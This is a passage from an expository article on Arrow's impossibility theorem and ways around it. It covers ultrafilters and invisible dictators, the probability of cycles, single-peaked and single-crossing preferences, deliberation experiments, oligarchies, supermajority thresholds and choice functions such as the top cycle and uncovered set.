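3. If two sets are in it, so is the set of people who belong to both.
4. If a set in the family is the union of two others, at least one of those two is in it.

Weak Pareto gives the second property, and the splitting step gives the third and fourth. For the third, suppose G and H are both decisive, and split G into the members it shares with H and the rest. One of these parts is decisive. The rest can't be, because they share no members with H, and the two groups could demand opposite results. So the shared members are decisive.

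The simplest kind of ultrafilter, called principal, consists of all the sets that contain one particular person, and that person is the dictator. As *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) explains, every ultrafilter on a finite set is principal, so Arrow's theorem follows directly from Kirman and Sondermann's.

An infinite set also has ultrafilters that are not principal. If the decisive groups form such an ultrafilter, no finite group is decisive, since repeatedly splitting one would produce a dictator. So every group that leaves out only finitely many people is decisive, by the fourth property. If the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, either the even-numbered people or the odd-numbered people are also decisive, but not both.

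Such a rule has no dictator, but it is hardly more democratic. Three alternatives can be ranked in only 13 ways, so at any profile the people fall into at most 13 camps, each with a single ranking. Exactly one camp is decisive, and its strict preferences become the group's, whatever the other camps want. It is as if the rule followed one voter who isn't in the population, whom Kirman and Sondermann called an invisible dictator. Mathematically, this voter is an extra point added to the population. The set of all ultrafilters on the numbered people contains one point for each person, and the remaining points are the invisible dictators.

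The decisive camp can also be a small part of the population. If we sort the people by the last three digits of their numbers, one of the thousand classes must be decisive. If the numbers follow the order of birth, the people born more than a million years from now can together overrule everyone born before them. No one can write such a rule down explicitly, since the proof that non-principal ultrafilters exist relies on the axiom of choice. Alain Lewis showed that if an algorithm can compute the rule, then at every profile there is some person whose strict preferences the group follows, though that person may change from one profile to another.

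None of this helps a finite group, however large. For eight billion people, 33 rounds of splitting are enough to reach one person.

### How rare the cycles can be

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that there is at least one bad profile. With 11 voters, three alternatives and no ties, there are about 363 million profiles, and a rule that produced a cycle at only one of them would be good enough in practice. Quantitative versions of the theorem rule this out, assuming that each voter independently chooses a ranking without ties and that every such ranking is equally likely.

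Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*, found a formula for how often the result is consistent. For a rule that satisfies independence and treats three alternatives alike, the corresponding formula for a cycle is:

P(cycle) = ¼ × [1 + 3 × Σ w(S) × (−⅓)^|S|]

The sum runs over all sets of voters S, and |S| is the number of voters in the set. The weight w(S), the square of a Fourier coefficient, measures how much the result of a pairwise vote depends on the votes of S taken jointly. The weights add up to 1, and only sets with an odd number of voters have nonzero weight. Under a dictatorship, the dictator alone has weight 1, so the probability of a cycle is zero. Under majority rule with three voters, each voter alone has weight ¼ and the set of all three has the other ¼. The formula then gives 1/18, which matches a direct count, since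 12 of the 216 profiles produce a cycle.

Weight on larger sets does less to prevent cycles, so cycles disappear only when all the weight is on single voters. A vote with two possible results must then depend on one voter alone. If the probability of a cycle is 1%, the formula implies that sets of three or more voters have at most 4.5% of the weight. A rule is balanced if each alternative in a pair is equally likely to win. Kalai proved that a balanced rule with a cycle probability below ε differs from some dictatorship on at most a fraction Kε of profiles, where the constant K is the same for any number of voters.

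An unbalanced rule can also avoid cycles by almost always putting the same alternative first. Mossel therefore measured how far a rule is from the nearest one on his list of degenerate rules, which includes dictatorships and fixed orders. He proved that the probability of a cycle has a lower limit that depends on this distance but not on the number of voters. Part of his argument explains why having more voters doesn't prevent cycles. If one voter can often change the result between A and B, and another can often change the result between B and C, then reasonably often both can do so at the same profile, and some choice of their two rankings produces a cycle.

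Mossel's lower limit was extremely small. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, improved it. For k alternatives, if a rule satisfies independence and

P(cycle) ≤ C × (ε/k²)³,

then it agrees with a degenerate rule on all but a fraction ε of profiles. C is a constant that does not depend on the rule, the number of voters or the number of alternatives. Keller also showed that the cube is the right power, apart from logarithmic factors. But he noted that the C his proof provides is extremely small, so a designer can't put numbers into the formula and learn anything about a particular election.

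A matching result applies to rules like the Borda count, which always produce a ranking but violate independence. The test is to draw two random profiles, with each voter ranking A and B the same way in both, and check whether the group's ranking of A and B changes. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) sets out an argument by Noam Nisan that if such changes are rare enough for every pair of alternatives, the rule must again be close to a degenerate one.

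The weakest assumption in all these results is the one about voters. Mossel extended his theorem to other distributions, but voters must still choose independently, every ranking must have some chance of being chosen, and each ranking must be as likely as its reverse. Real voters share information and parties, and many rankings are much more common than their opposites. The results therefore exclude a rule that works well for all kinds of electorates, but they do not exclude one that rarely produces a cycle in a particular town.

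### Computer-checked proofs

Arrow's first published proof contained minor mistakes. According to *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023), Julian Blau found them, and Arrow then adjusted his conditions and simplified the proof. Computers have since checked several versions. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) reports that Tobias Nipkow put two of Geanakoplos's proofs into the proof checker Isabelle, in about 350 and 300 lines. He found no errors in the first, though one statement needed an extra 20-line proof. In the other, he found two omissions in the central lemma, which at first prevented him from formalising it. Freek Wiedijk wrote a longer version for another checker, Mizar. Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin used induction to reduce the theorem to its smallest case, two people and three alternatives, which a computer can search completely.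 *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem via Kalai's Fourier Analysis* formalises a version of Kalai's argument in the proof checker Lean, for three alternatives, no ties and the same rule for every pair. Because the theorem has been checked so often, anyone who wants to avoid its conclusion has to dispute its conditions.

### A topological account

*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) describes the conflict geometrically. It builds on a model by Yuliy Baryshnikov in which each of the six strict rankings of A, B and C is a triangle whose corners are its three pairwise preferences. Two triangles share an edge if their rankings differ only by swapping two neighbouring alternatives. The six triangles form a closed band, and its two rims correspond to the two possible cycles, A over B over C over A and the reverse. If preferences have to be transitive,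 either cycle implies every preference and its opposite, so the two cycles amount to the same contradiction and the rims should be glued together. The rims run in opposite directions, so the gluing needs a twist and produces a Klein bottle, which Quanta Magazine's *How Voting Is Like a Klein Bottle* (2026) describes as a surface with no distinct inside or outside. For Arrow's theorem, the paper first fills in each cycle as a triangle of its own, which gives a different one-sided surface, the real projective plane. It shows that a rule satisfying weak Pareto and independence has no dictator exactly when the surface for its possible results is one-sided. The paper calls this a reformulation of the theorem, not an independent proof, because it relies on D'Antoni's result that such a rule must produce a cycle.

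## Limiting the preferences the rule must handle

If the designer of a voting rule knows enough about the voters to rule out majority cycles, she can drop unrestricted domain and use pairwise majority, which satisfies Arrow's other conditions. Since she chooses the rule before anyone votes, she has to get that knowledge from the nature of the decision.

Limiting the preferences a rule must handle does not require knowing that people agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible and Mama as cold as possible, while Baby prefers warm to hot and hot to cold. No two bears have the same ranking, but they all judge porridge by its temperature, and this is enough to prevent a cycle.

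### Single-peaked preferences

Suppose the alternatives lie along a line, such as a scale of temperatures or tax rates. A person's ranking is single-peaked on that line if, on each side of her favourite alternative (her peak), she likes alternatives less the further they are from it. Someone whose favourite tax rate is 20% can't prefer 70% to 40%, but she may rank 40% above or below 10%, because they are on opposite sides of her peak. A profile is single-peaked if everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line.

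An equivalent test is that, of any three alternatives, nobody ranks the middle one last. On the line A–B–C this excludes two of the six rankings, ACB and CAB. Of the 11 voters (5 ABC, 4 BCA, 2 CAB), only the last two fail to fit. Suppose they had CBA instead:

| Voters | Ranking | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A over B over C | A |
| 4 | B over C over A | B |
| 2 | C over B over A | C |

If the eleven voters stand in order of their peaks, the sixth is in the middle, and her peak is B. B beats A by 6 to 5 and C by 9 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 5, so the group ranking is B over C over A.

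Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the middle voter's peak beats every other alternative in a majority vote. The middle voter and everyone to her right have their peaks at that point or further right, so they all prefer it to any alternative on its left, and they are a majority. Likewise, the middle voter and everyone to her left form a majority that prefers it to any alternative on its right.

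The rest of the group preference is also a ranking. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) give a short proof for ballots without ties in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*. If the group preference were not a ranking, some three alternatives would form a cycle. The middle alternative in the left-to-right order would lose to one of the outer two, say the left one, and the left one would lose to the right one. Any two majorities share a voter, so some voter prefers the right alternative to the left one and the left one to the middle one. That voter ranks the middle alternative last, which single-peakedness forbids.

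On such profiles, majority voting has no dictator as long as every voter can sometimes be outvoted. The group ranking may not match any voter's ranking. For example, if three voters rank four options ABCD, BCDA and CBAD, the majority ranking is BCAD.

Choosing the median peak also gives voters no reason to misreport. A voter whose peak is left of the median can move the result only by claiming a peak to the right of it, which moves the result further from her true peak.

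### Phantom voters

With an even number of voters, ties can prevent majority votes from producing a ranking. If one of the BCA voters in the altered example doesn't vote, A ties with both B and C by 5 to 5, but B beats C by 8 to 2. No ranking can have A tied with both B and C and also put B above C.

The solution is to add a phantom voter, a fixed ballot that is single-peaked on the same line. The group ranking is then B over A over C if the phantom's ballot is BAC, and A over B over C if it is ABC. Weak Pareto still holds because the real voters outnumber the phantom, and independence still holds because the phantom's ballot never changes. But the phantom is not neutral, because its ballot decides every tie. A designer might reasonably give it a ranking that puts the status quo first.

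Hervé Moulin introduced phantom peaks in 1980 and used them to describe a family of rules for picking one point on a fixed line. For n voters, each rule adds n − 1 phantom peaks to the voters' reported peaks and selects the median of all 2n − 1. Moulin proved that these are the only rules that treat voters alike, never choose an alternative when everyone prefers another, and never let a voter gain from a false report.

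The positions of the phantoms work like a majority requirement. Suppose 11 people are setting a tax and there are ten phantoms. With five phantoms at each end of the scale, the result is the ordinary median. With eight at the low end and two at the high end, the result is the third-lowest real peak, so the tax rises only as far as nine of the 11 people want.

### Lining up the voters instead

Sometimes the voters are easier to order than the alternatives. Suppose the voters stand in a row from poorest to richest and the alternatives are tax rates. If someone prefers a higher rate to a lower one, everyone poorer probably agrees, because they gain more from the spending. A profile is single-crossing if the voters can be ordered so that, for every pair of alternatives, support switches from one to the other at most once along the row.

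With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's entire ranking is then the majority ranking. If she prefers x to y, the voter on at least one end of the row must agree with her, or opinion on x and y would switch twice. Everyone between her and that voter agrees too, and together they are a majority. The altered profile of 11 voters is single-crossing in the order ABC, BCA, CBA, so the sixth voter's ranking, BCA, is the majority ranking.

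Neither single-peakedness nor single-crossing implies the other. Voters with the rankings ABC, CAB and CBA are single-crossing in that order, but they are not single-peaked, because each alternative is ranked last by someone and the middle alternative on a single-peaked line never is. Voters with the rankings ABCD, ABDC, BACD and BADC are single-peaked on the line C–B–A–D, but they are not single-crossing in any order. The two who prefer A to B would have to fill one half of the order, and so would the two who prefer C to D, which is impossible because these pairs share exactly one voter. However, Elkind and colleagues show that a single-crossing profile is also single-peaked if every alternative is someone's favourite.

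In 1966 Amartya Sen proposed a weaker condition, value restriction, that covers both. Among any three alternatives, there must be one that nobody ranks first of the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks third. Single-peaked profiles qualify because nobody ranks the middle alternative third. If people are choosing a site for a polluting factory along a road and each wants it as far away as possible, nobody ranks the middle site first. If voters compare two European cities and one American city and all care first about the continent, nobody ranks the American city second.

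The original 11 voters violate value restriction, because each alternative is first for one group, second for another and third for the remaining one. They therefore also violate single-peakedness and single-crossing. A profile violates value restriction exactly when there are three alternatives A, B and C that one voter ranks ABC, another BCA and another CAB.

With an odd number of voters and no ties, value restriction prevents cycles. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so someone prefers A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks the options ABC. By the same reasoning, someone ranks them BCA and someone else CAB. Each option is then ranked first, second and last by different voters, which value restriction rules out.

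Value restriction is the weakest condition that prevents majority cycles if the designer can only limit the list of rankings from which voters choose. Suppose the list includes ABC, BCA and CAB. If five voters pick ABC, five BCA and one CAB, the majority prefers A to B by 6 to 5, B to C by 10 to 1 and C to A by 6 to 5. A list that prevents such cycles for every odd number of voters is called a Condorcet domain, and *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) counts single-peaked and single-crossing lists among the examples. Six alternatives have 720 rankings, of which a value-restricted list can contain at most 45, a single-peaked list 32 and a single-crossing list 16.

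### Testing real ballots

We can check whether a set of ballots is single-peaked along some line without having to guess the line first. The method Elkind and colleagues describe builds the line from the ends inwards, because only an alternative at an end can be ranked last on a single-peaked ballot.

1. List every alternative that is last on some ballot. If there are three or more, no line exists.
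2. Put the listed alternatives at the ends of the line and delete them from the ballots.
3. Repeat with the alternatives that are left, placing each next to the left or right part of the line. If a voter ranks an alternative above the last one placed on the left and below the last one placed on the right, it must go on the left, unless it is her favourite of those left.
4. If two alternatives need the same place, or one needs both places, no line exists.

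If three voters submit the ballots EDBCA, EDCBA and DECAB, A and B go at the ends of the order because each is last on some ballot. Among the remaining three alternatives, everyone ranks C last. The first voter ranks C above A and below B, so C goes next to A. If C went next to B, she would prefer the alternatives on both sides of C to C itself. D and E can then go in either order, so both A–C–D–E–B and A–C–E–D–B work. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of entries on the ballots. The original 11 voters' ballots fail at the first step.

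An exact test is too strict for most real data. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) describes a large electorate in which everyone votes either ABCD or DCBA. If one more voter submits ABDC, no line fits, although that ballot is only one swap away from ABCD. Researchers therefore measure how far a profile is from being single-peaked by counting the fewest voters or alternatives they would have to remove, or the fewest swaps of neighbouring alternatives they would have to make.

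Finding the fewest alternatives to remove is fast. Finding the fewest voters to remove is NP-complete, so no fast method is known for large cases. But if the designer fixes the line in advance, she only has to count the ballots that don't fit it. Fixing the line first is also better practice, because a line chosen to fit one set of ballots may have no meaning and may not fit the next set.

### What real rankings look like

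Exact single-peakedness is very rare. Elkind and colleagues report that PrefLib, the standard public library of preference data, contains no single-peaked profile among its complete rankings without ties. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports some single-peaked elections in its own collection but describes them as degenerate because the voters had so few different first choices.

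*On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) points out that when a profile does fit a line, chance is an unlikely explanation. If 11 voters rank three alternatives at random, some line fits all of their rankings about 3.5% of the time. With five alternatives, the probability is less than one in 50 million.

Often only some people's preferences fit a single line. List, Luskin and their co-authors measured this in groups of 132 to 343 people who ranked three to five options on thirteen public issues. The best line fitted between 24% and 83% of people. The low figures came from questions with no obvious scale, such as whether an electricity company should put cost, the environment or reliability first. Researchers can also look for the best line when no line fits perfectly, as *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) does for candidates in French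 election surveys and for US Supreme Court justices.

A designer who relies on a line must therefore decide how to treat ballots that don't fit it. If she rejects them, people with unusual opinions lose their votes. If she accepts them, she needs a fallback for cycles, and since the complete rule then handles every profile, it must violate another of Arrow's conditions. If the choice is a number, such as a tax rate, she can avoid the problem by asking each voter only for a favourite figure and choosing the median. This always gives an answer, but a majority may prefer a different figure if people's full rankings are not single-peaked.

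Cycles can be rare even when voters' preferences are not perfectly structured. Several empirical studies have found few cycles in real elections, though researchers still dispute how rare they are.

### Whether discussion helps

If people disagree partly because they are thinking about different things, discussion might bring them closer to arranging the options along a common line, even if they still prefer different options. Someone learning about electricity might discover that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive of the three. She can then rank them by how much she would pay for cleaner power. Christian List calls agreement on such a scale meta-agreement, to distinguish it from agreement on which option is best.

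In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this with nine Deliberative Polls, six of them run for Texas electricity companies. In each poll, organisers interviewed a random sample of the public, sent them balanced briefing papers and brought them together for a weekend. Participants talked in randomly assigned small groups with neutral moderators, questioned panels of experts and then answered the original questions again. For each issue, the researchers compared the share of participants who fitted the best line before and after the weekend.

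| Public attention to the issue beforehand | Issues | Mean share before | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.49 | +0.14 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.31 | +0.12 |
| High | 3 | 0.75 | −0.01 |

The average rise over all thirteen issues was 0.10. The largest, from 0.52 to 0.80, came when 132 people in the New Haven area discussed whether towns should share property-tax revenue. The options ran from full local control to compulsory sharing, so they had a natural order.

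The shares are not directly comparable because the best line fits at least two thirds of voters when there are three alternatives and no ties, but may fit only one third when there are four. The high-attention issues all had three alternatives, so a share of 0.75 is not far above the minimum. The pattern remained when List and colleagues adjusted for this.

The chance that two participants shared a first choice rose on only four issues and fell slightly on average, so participants did not simply come to agree. Learning seems to have mattered. On the ten issues with a usable knowledge test, the share rose by 0.15 among participants who scored well at the end and by 0.05 among the others. But people who score well may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that learning caused the change. Better evidence comes from New Haven, where half the participants discussed the airport first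 and half discussed taxes first. In each half, most or all of the movement on taxes came while it was discussing taxes.

It is less clear that the weekends prevented any cycles, because every issue already had a Condorcet winner before discussion began. On eight of the thirteen issues, a different alternative won afterwards. In computer simulations by List and colleagues, a higher share made a Condorcet winner more likely, but a high share does not guarantee one. The original 11 voters have a share of 9/11, or 0.82, higher than any of the thirteen issues reached after discussion, and they still produce a cycle.

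Discussion may also do harm. PoliSciData's *Deliberation Challenges Received Wisdom* summarises simulations in which strongly biased participants ended up with irrational group preferences after deliberating.

### More than one dimension

The town's options can be arranged on a line by cost, from building nothing to building a bridge to building a tunnel. But a third of the citizens wanted the tunnel most and the bridge least. They must have cared about something besides cost, perhaps the view, and their ballots helped create the cycle.

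When policies vary along two or more dimensions, majority voting usually has no stable winner. Suppose policies are points on a plane, with spending on one axis and regulation on the other. Three voters have ideal policies that form a triangle, and each prefers policies closer to her ideal. If a policy is not on the side joining two voters' ideals, the nearest point on that side is closer to both ideals, so those two voters prefer it and can outvote the third. No point lies on all three sides, so every policy loses to some other policy.

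Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if no policy is stable, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, even one far from what any voter wants. Whoever controls the order of the votes can therefore obtain any result, provided the others vote sincerely each time. Norman Schofield extended the result in 1978 to a much wider class of preferences. A stable policy does exist in some cases, such as when the other voters' ideal policies balance in pairs on opposite sides of one central voter's, but a small change in one person's opinion can upset the balance.

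Some researchers have generalised single-peakedness to several dimensions, but this gives little protection against majority cycles, even when it fits more voters. Elkind and colleagues report that two-dimensional versions fit 47% to 65% of voters in real election data. They also prove that every profile with up to four alternatives is single-peaked in two dimensions, including those that produce cycles.

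### Economic preferences

Economists often assume, for example, that people prefer more of each good to less and mixtures to extremes. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) surveys whether a rule can satisfy Arrow's other conditions under assumptions like these. Such a rule exists when the alternatives lie on one line and preferences are single-peaked. Otherwise, some version of the impossibility usually holds, for both public goods and divisions of private goods.

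Many of the proofs follow a method that Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite introduced in 1979. Suppose a town spends money on parks and policing, and everyone wants more of both. As in Arrow's example of two people sharing two goods, citizens could still rank some sets of three budgets in any order. Arrow's theorem applies to each such set, so each has a dictator. Two sets that share two budgets must have the same dictator, because two people who disagree can't both prevail on the same pair. Through these overlaps, one person is dictator over all the budgets on which citizens could disagree. Single-peaked preferences can therefore let a town set its total tax by majority vote, but they don't help it rank ways of dividing the money between parks and policing once the total can vary too.

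## Asking for less than a full ranking

A designer who knows nothing about the voters can still avoid Arrow's theorem by not requiring a full ranking. Majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except the one that the group's preferences form an ordering. Arrow first defended that condition as a matter of rationality, but Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, thought only individuals could be rational. He and Gordon Tullock later based a theory of constitutions on the premise that only individuals choose, which they stated in their chapter *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*.

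Buchanan even saw some good in cycles. In later remarks quoted by Econlib (2013), he said he had worried less about unstable outcomes than about discrimination against minorities. If majorities keep changing, the losers of one round can win the next. This is a fair point about a legislature that passes a budget every year, but winning a later vote does little for the opponents of a bridge that the town has already built.

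Arrow gave a different reason in the 1963 edition of his book. With a transitive group preference, he argued, the final choice does not depend on the path taken to it. He left the idea there, and Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, made it exact. Suppose a committee splits a long list of alternatives into shorter lists, chooses from each, and then chooses again from the alternatives it has kept. If C(S) is what the group chooses from a set S, the procedure is path independent when

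C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T))

for all sets S and T. However the committee splits the list, it ends with the same choice.

Majority voting fails this test with the 11 voters (5 ABC, 4 BCA, 2 CAB). If they first vote within {A, B} and {B, C}, they keep A and B, and then choose A. If they first vote within {A, C} and {B, C}, they keep C and B, and then choose B. A hiring committee has a problem if its choice depends on how a secretary sorted the applications into piles, so this defence of group ordering does not rely on treating the group as a person.

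But path independence does not require a full ranking. Two weaker conditions on the group preference are common, and each allows patterns that a full ranking rules out.

| Demand | Definition | A pattern it newly allows |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-transitivity | If the group strictly prefers x to y and y to z, it strictly prefers x to z | A above B, with C tied with both |
| Acyclicity | Strict group preferences never form a cycle | A above B and B above C, with A and C tied |

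### When only strict preference is transitive

Quasi-transitivity is enough for path independence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Some rules satisfy quasi-transitivity together with Arrow's other conditions. One such rule puts x above y if everyone prefers x to y, and ties them if neither is unanimously preferred. If the four BCA voters stayed away, the other seven would all prefer A to B but disagree about C, so this rule would put A above B and tie C with both. With all 11 voters present, it ties all three. Amartya Sen, who showed in 1969 that the conditions are compatible, did not expect people to find his rule attractive.

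The alternatives to it are no better, because in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written in 1969, Gibbard (2014) proved that every such rule is a "liberum veto oligarchy". The name comes from the old Polish parliament, where any deputy could block a bill. Each rule has a set of oligarchs, which in a dictatorship has only one member. If all the oligarchs strictly prefer x to y, so does the group. Each oligarch also has a veto, so the group never ranks y above x if she strictly prefers x to y.

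Arrow's proof by decisive groups needs full transitivity to split a decisive group into smaller ones. But the step that extends a group's power from one pair to every pair needs transitivity only for strict preferences, so it still works when full transitivity is dropped. Suppose the seven voters who prefer A to B are decisive, and so are the nine who prefer B to C. The electorate as a whole then ranks A above B and B above C, so it must rank A above C. Only the five ABC voters prefer A to C. Because they prevailed against everyone else, they are decisive over every pair.

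By the same argument, the people who belong to both of any two decisive groups also form a decisive group. With finitely many people, there is therefore a smallest decisive group, whose members belong to every other decisive group. Leaving aside ballots with ties, if the group ranking put x above y when one of these members preferred y, the people who preferred x would form a decisive group without her. This is impossible because she belongs to every decisive group, so she has a veto.

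If the rule treats voters alike, the oligarchy has to include all of them. Everyone then has a veto, and the group can prefer one alternative to another only if nobody prefers the opposite. Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, think unanimity rules may suit some small committees but are impractical wherever preferences are bound to conflict.

*Arrovian juntas* shows that an oligarchy remains even if the group may leave disputed pairs unranked instead of calling them ties. It also gets Arrow's dictator as a by-product. If the group must rank every pair strictly, only one person can have a veto, because two people with vetoes could disagree about a pair and leave it unranked. Holliday and Kelley's own model also gives up completeness, but it escapes by relaxing independence as well.

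### Ruling out only cycles

Acyclicity is an even weaker requirement. It is appealing because, as Blau and Deb (1977) explain in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, it still allows a choice from every finite set of alternatives. If each alternative in the set lost to another, one could move from any alternative to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. Because the set is finite, these moves would eventually return to an earlier alternative and complete a cycle. So without cycles, at least one alternative is unbeaten.

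This weaker requirement gives up path independence, so the result can depend on the order in which the group compares the alternatives. Suppose the group prefers A to B and B to C, and ties A with C. Only A is unbeaten among the three. But if the group first compares A with B, it drops B, the only alternative that beats C, and then chooses both A and C because they tie.

Even this weaker demand leads to vetoes once a designer adds other reasonable conditions. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein published the best-known result in 1972. As Ferejohn and Grether (1977), in *Some new impossibility theorems*, state it, someone has a veto over every pair if the rule

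- gives an acyclic group preference at every profile,
- satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and
- satisfies May's positive responsiveness, so that a single voter's move towards x is enough to break a tie in x's favour.

Positive responsiveness is the condition to question here. Weakening group ordering helps by letting the group leave close contests tied, but positive responsiveness rules out nearly all of these ties. A rule that requires eight votes out of 11 violates positive responsiveness, because a contest that moves from 6–5 to 7–4 is still a tie.

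Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, assume unrestricted domain, independence, weak Pareto and acyclicity, but not positive responsiveness. They show that when there are more alternatives than people, someone must have a veto over at least a certain number of pairs, which depends on how many alternatives and people there are. As the number of alternatives grows, the share of pairs that one person can veto approaches 100%. The result applies to a board of 11 considering hundreds of applicants, but not to a city electing a mayor from six candidates, because the voters outnumber the candidates.

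In the city, groups hold the vetoes. Blau and Deb assumed independence, neutrality and monotonicity (an alternative never loses ground when a voter moves towards it). They proved that if the voters are divided into no more groups than there are alternatives, at least one group has a veto. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) gives the example of five candidates and five equal groups, where any fifth of the electorate can block a result if the rule treats voters alike. The theorem holds even if acyclicity is replaced by the requirement that some candidate always be unbeaten. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) also uses group vetoes to prove impossibility theorems that do not require more alternatives than people.

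### How large a majority prevents cycles

Supermajority rules are the most familiar way to give groups a veto. Suppose the group prefers x to y only if enough voters do, and ties them otherwise. With n voters and k alternatives, cycles are impossible if "enough" means

more than n(k − 1)/k votes.

To see why, suppose there were a cycle. It would have at most k steps, and at each step fewer than n/k voters would fail to support the group's preference. Over the whole cycle, fewer than n voters would fail to support at least one step. At least one voter would therefore support every step, which is impossible because her preferences are a ranking and can't form a cycle.

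For 11 voters and three alternatives, the formula requires more than 7⅓ votes, so at least eight. Seven are not enough, because if one of the five ABC voters switched to CAB, A would beat B by 7 to 4, B would beat C by 8 to 3, and C would beat A by 7 to 4.

Nakamura's theorem of 1979, which *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) sets out, covers any voting rule defined by a list of winning coalitions. The Nakamura number of such a rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. An unbeaten alternative always exists if, and only if, there are fewer alternatives than this number. Under an eight-vote rule with 11 voters, each winning coalition leaves out at most three people. It takes four coalitions to leave out all 11, so the rule can handle three alternatives. The other thresholds work the same way:

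| Votes required out of 11 | Fewest voters who can block | Most alternatives with no risk of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 11 | 1 | No limit |

So with eleven alternatives, only unanimity is safe. MacIver (2017) explains why no fixed percentage works for every number of alternatives. Suppose there are as many voters as alternatives, and each voter's ranking starts one place further along the same circular list than the previous voter's. Then every alternative beats the next one with all the votes but one.

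Such rankings are easy to produce when people are dividing something. Suppose 11 people who each want as many chocolates as possible hold 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. Someone proposes that the person with ten give one to each of the others, so ten people gain and one loses. If the group repeats this with whoever now has ten, after 11 rounds everyone has what they started with, even though ten of the 11 people favoured each step. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) suggests that for this reason supermajority cycles may be a much more serious problem in economic decisions than they appear when all patterns of preference are equally likely. It proves that a rule that always follows near-unanimous preferences can't avoid cycles, so any rule that does avoid them must let at least one person block everyone else.

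The formula's threshold prevents cycles even at the worst profile, and a designer who can tolerate an occasional cycle may choose a lower one. But Holliday and Kelley point out that any lower threshold that lets the group express more strict preferences will produce a cycle at some profile. They credit this result to Ferejohn and Grether's *On a class of rational social decision procedures* (1974).

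If ranking one option above another takes eight votes, the original 11 voters rank only B above C, with nine votes. A gets only seven votes against B, and C gets only six against A, so A is tied with both. A and B are unbeaten, and the rule does not choose between them.

### Choosing a shortlist directly

All these rules first form a group preference and then look for the best alternative according to it. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, questions this order. He separates independence, the condition that preferences about unavailable alternatives should not affect the choice, from what he calls fixity, the condition that one group preference governs the choice whatever is available. In his view, Arrow's argument for independence undermines the case for fixity. If only the available alternatives matter, the group's view of A and B might reasonably change when C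 becomes available.

A choice function drops fixity. For every agenda it gives a choice set, a shortlist of one or more of the available alternatives, and the shortlists need not come from any single group preference. Something should still connect them, and Sen studied two conditions, known by Greek letters:

- **α**: an alternative on the shortlist from a large agenda is also on the shortlist from any smaller agenda that contains it.
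- **γ**: an alternative on the shortlists from two agendas is also on the shortlist when the two are merged.

A choice function that satisfies both α and γ always picks the best alternatives according to one fixed preference, which brings the vetoes back. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) reports that α causes the problem, since even much weaker versions of it lead to results like Arrow's. The example with 11 voters shows how α conflicts with majority rule. At least one alternative must be on the shortlist from {A, B, C}, and α requires it to be chosen from every pair that contains it, but a majority rejects it in one of those pairs. Requiring only γ leaves several usable functions.

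The top cycle is the smallest set of alternatives in which every member beats every alternative outside it. The uncovered set is finer, meaning that its shortlists are never longer and sometimes shorter. An alternative x covers y if x beats y and also beats everything that y beats, and the uncovered set contains the alternatives that nothing covers. For the 11 voters, both functions return A, B and C. The difference appears when somebody proposes D, an inferior copy of A that every voter ranks just below the original:

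| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A over D over B over C |
| 4 | B over C over A over D |
| 2 | C over A over D over B |

Everyone prefers A to D. But D beats B by 7 to 4, B still beats C, and C still beats A, so the majorities form a cycle through all four alternatives and the top cycle includes D. The uncovered set excludes D, because A beats D and beats B, the only alternative that D beats. If everyone prefers x to y, then anyone who prefers y to z also prefers x to z, so x beats every alternative that y beats and therefore covers y.

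The top cycle has an advantage over the uncovered set. D beats B, so D is chosen when only those two are available. When all four are available, the uncovered set keeps B and drops D, which B's supporters would have to justify. The top cycle avoids such reversals because, if its shortlist from a larger agenda includes anything from a smaller one, it includes everything shortlisted from the smaller one.

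| Property, with majority votes and no ties | Top cycle | Uncovered set |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies α | No | No |
| Satisfies γ | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves out any alternative that everyone ranks below another | No | Yes |
| Gives the same shortlist after an unlisted alternative withdraws | Yes | Not always |

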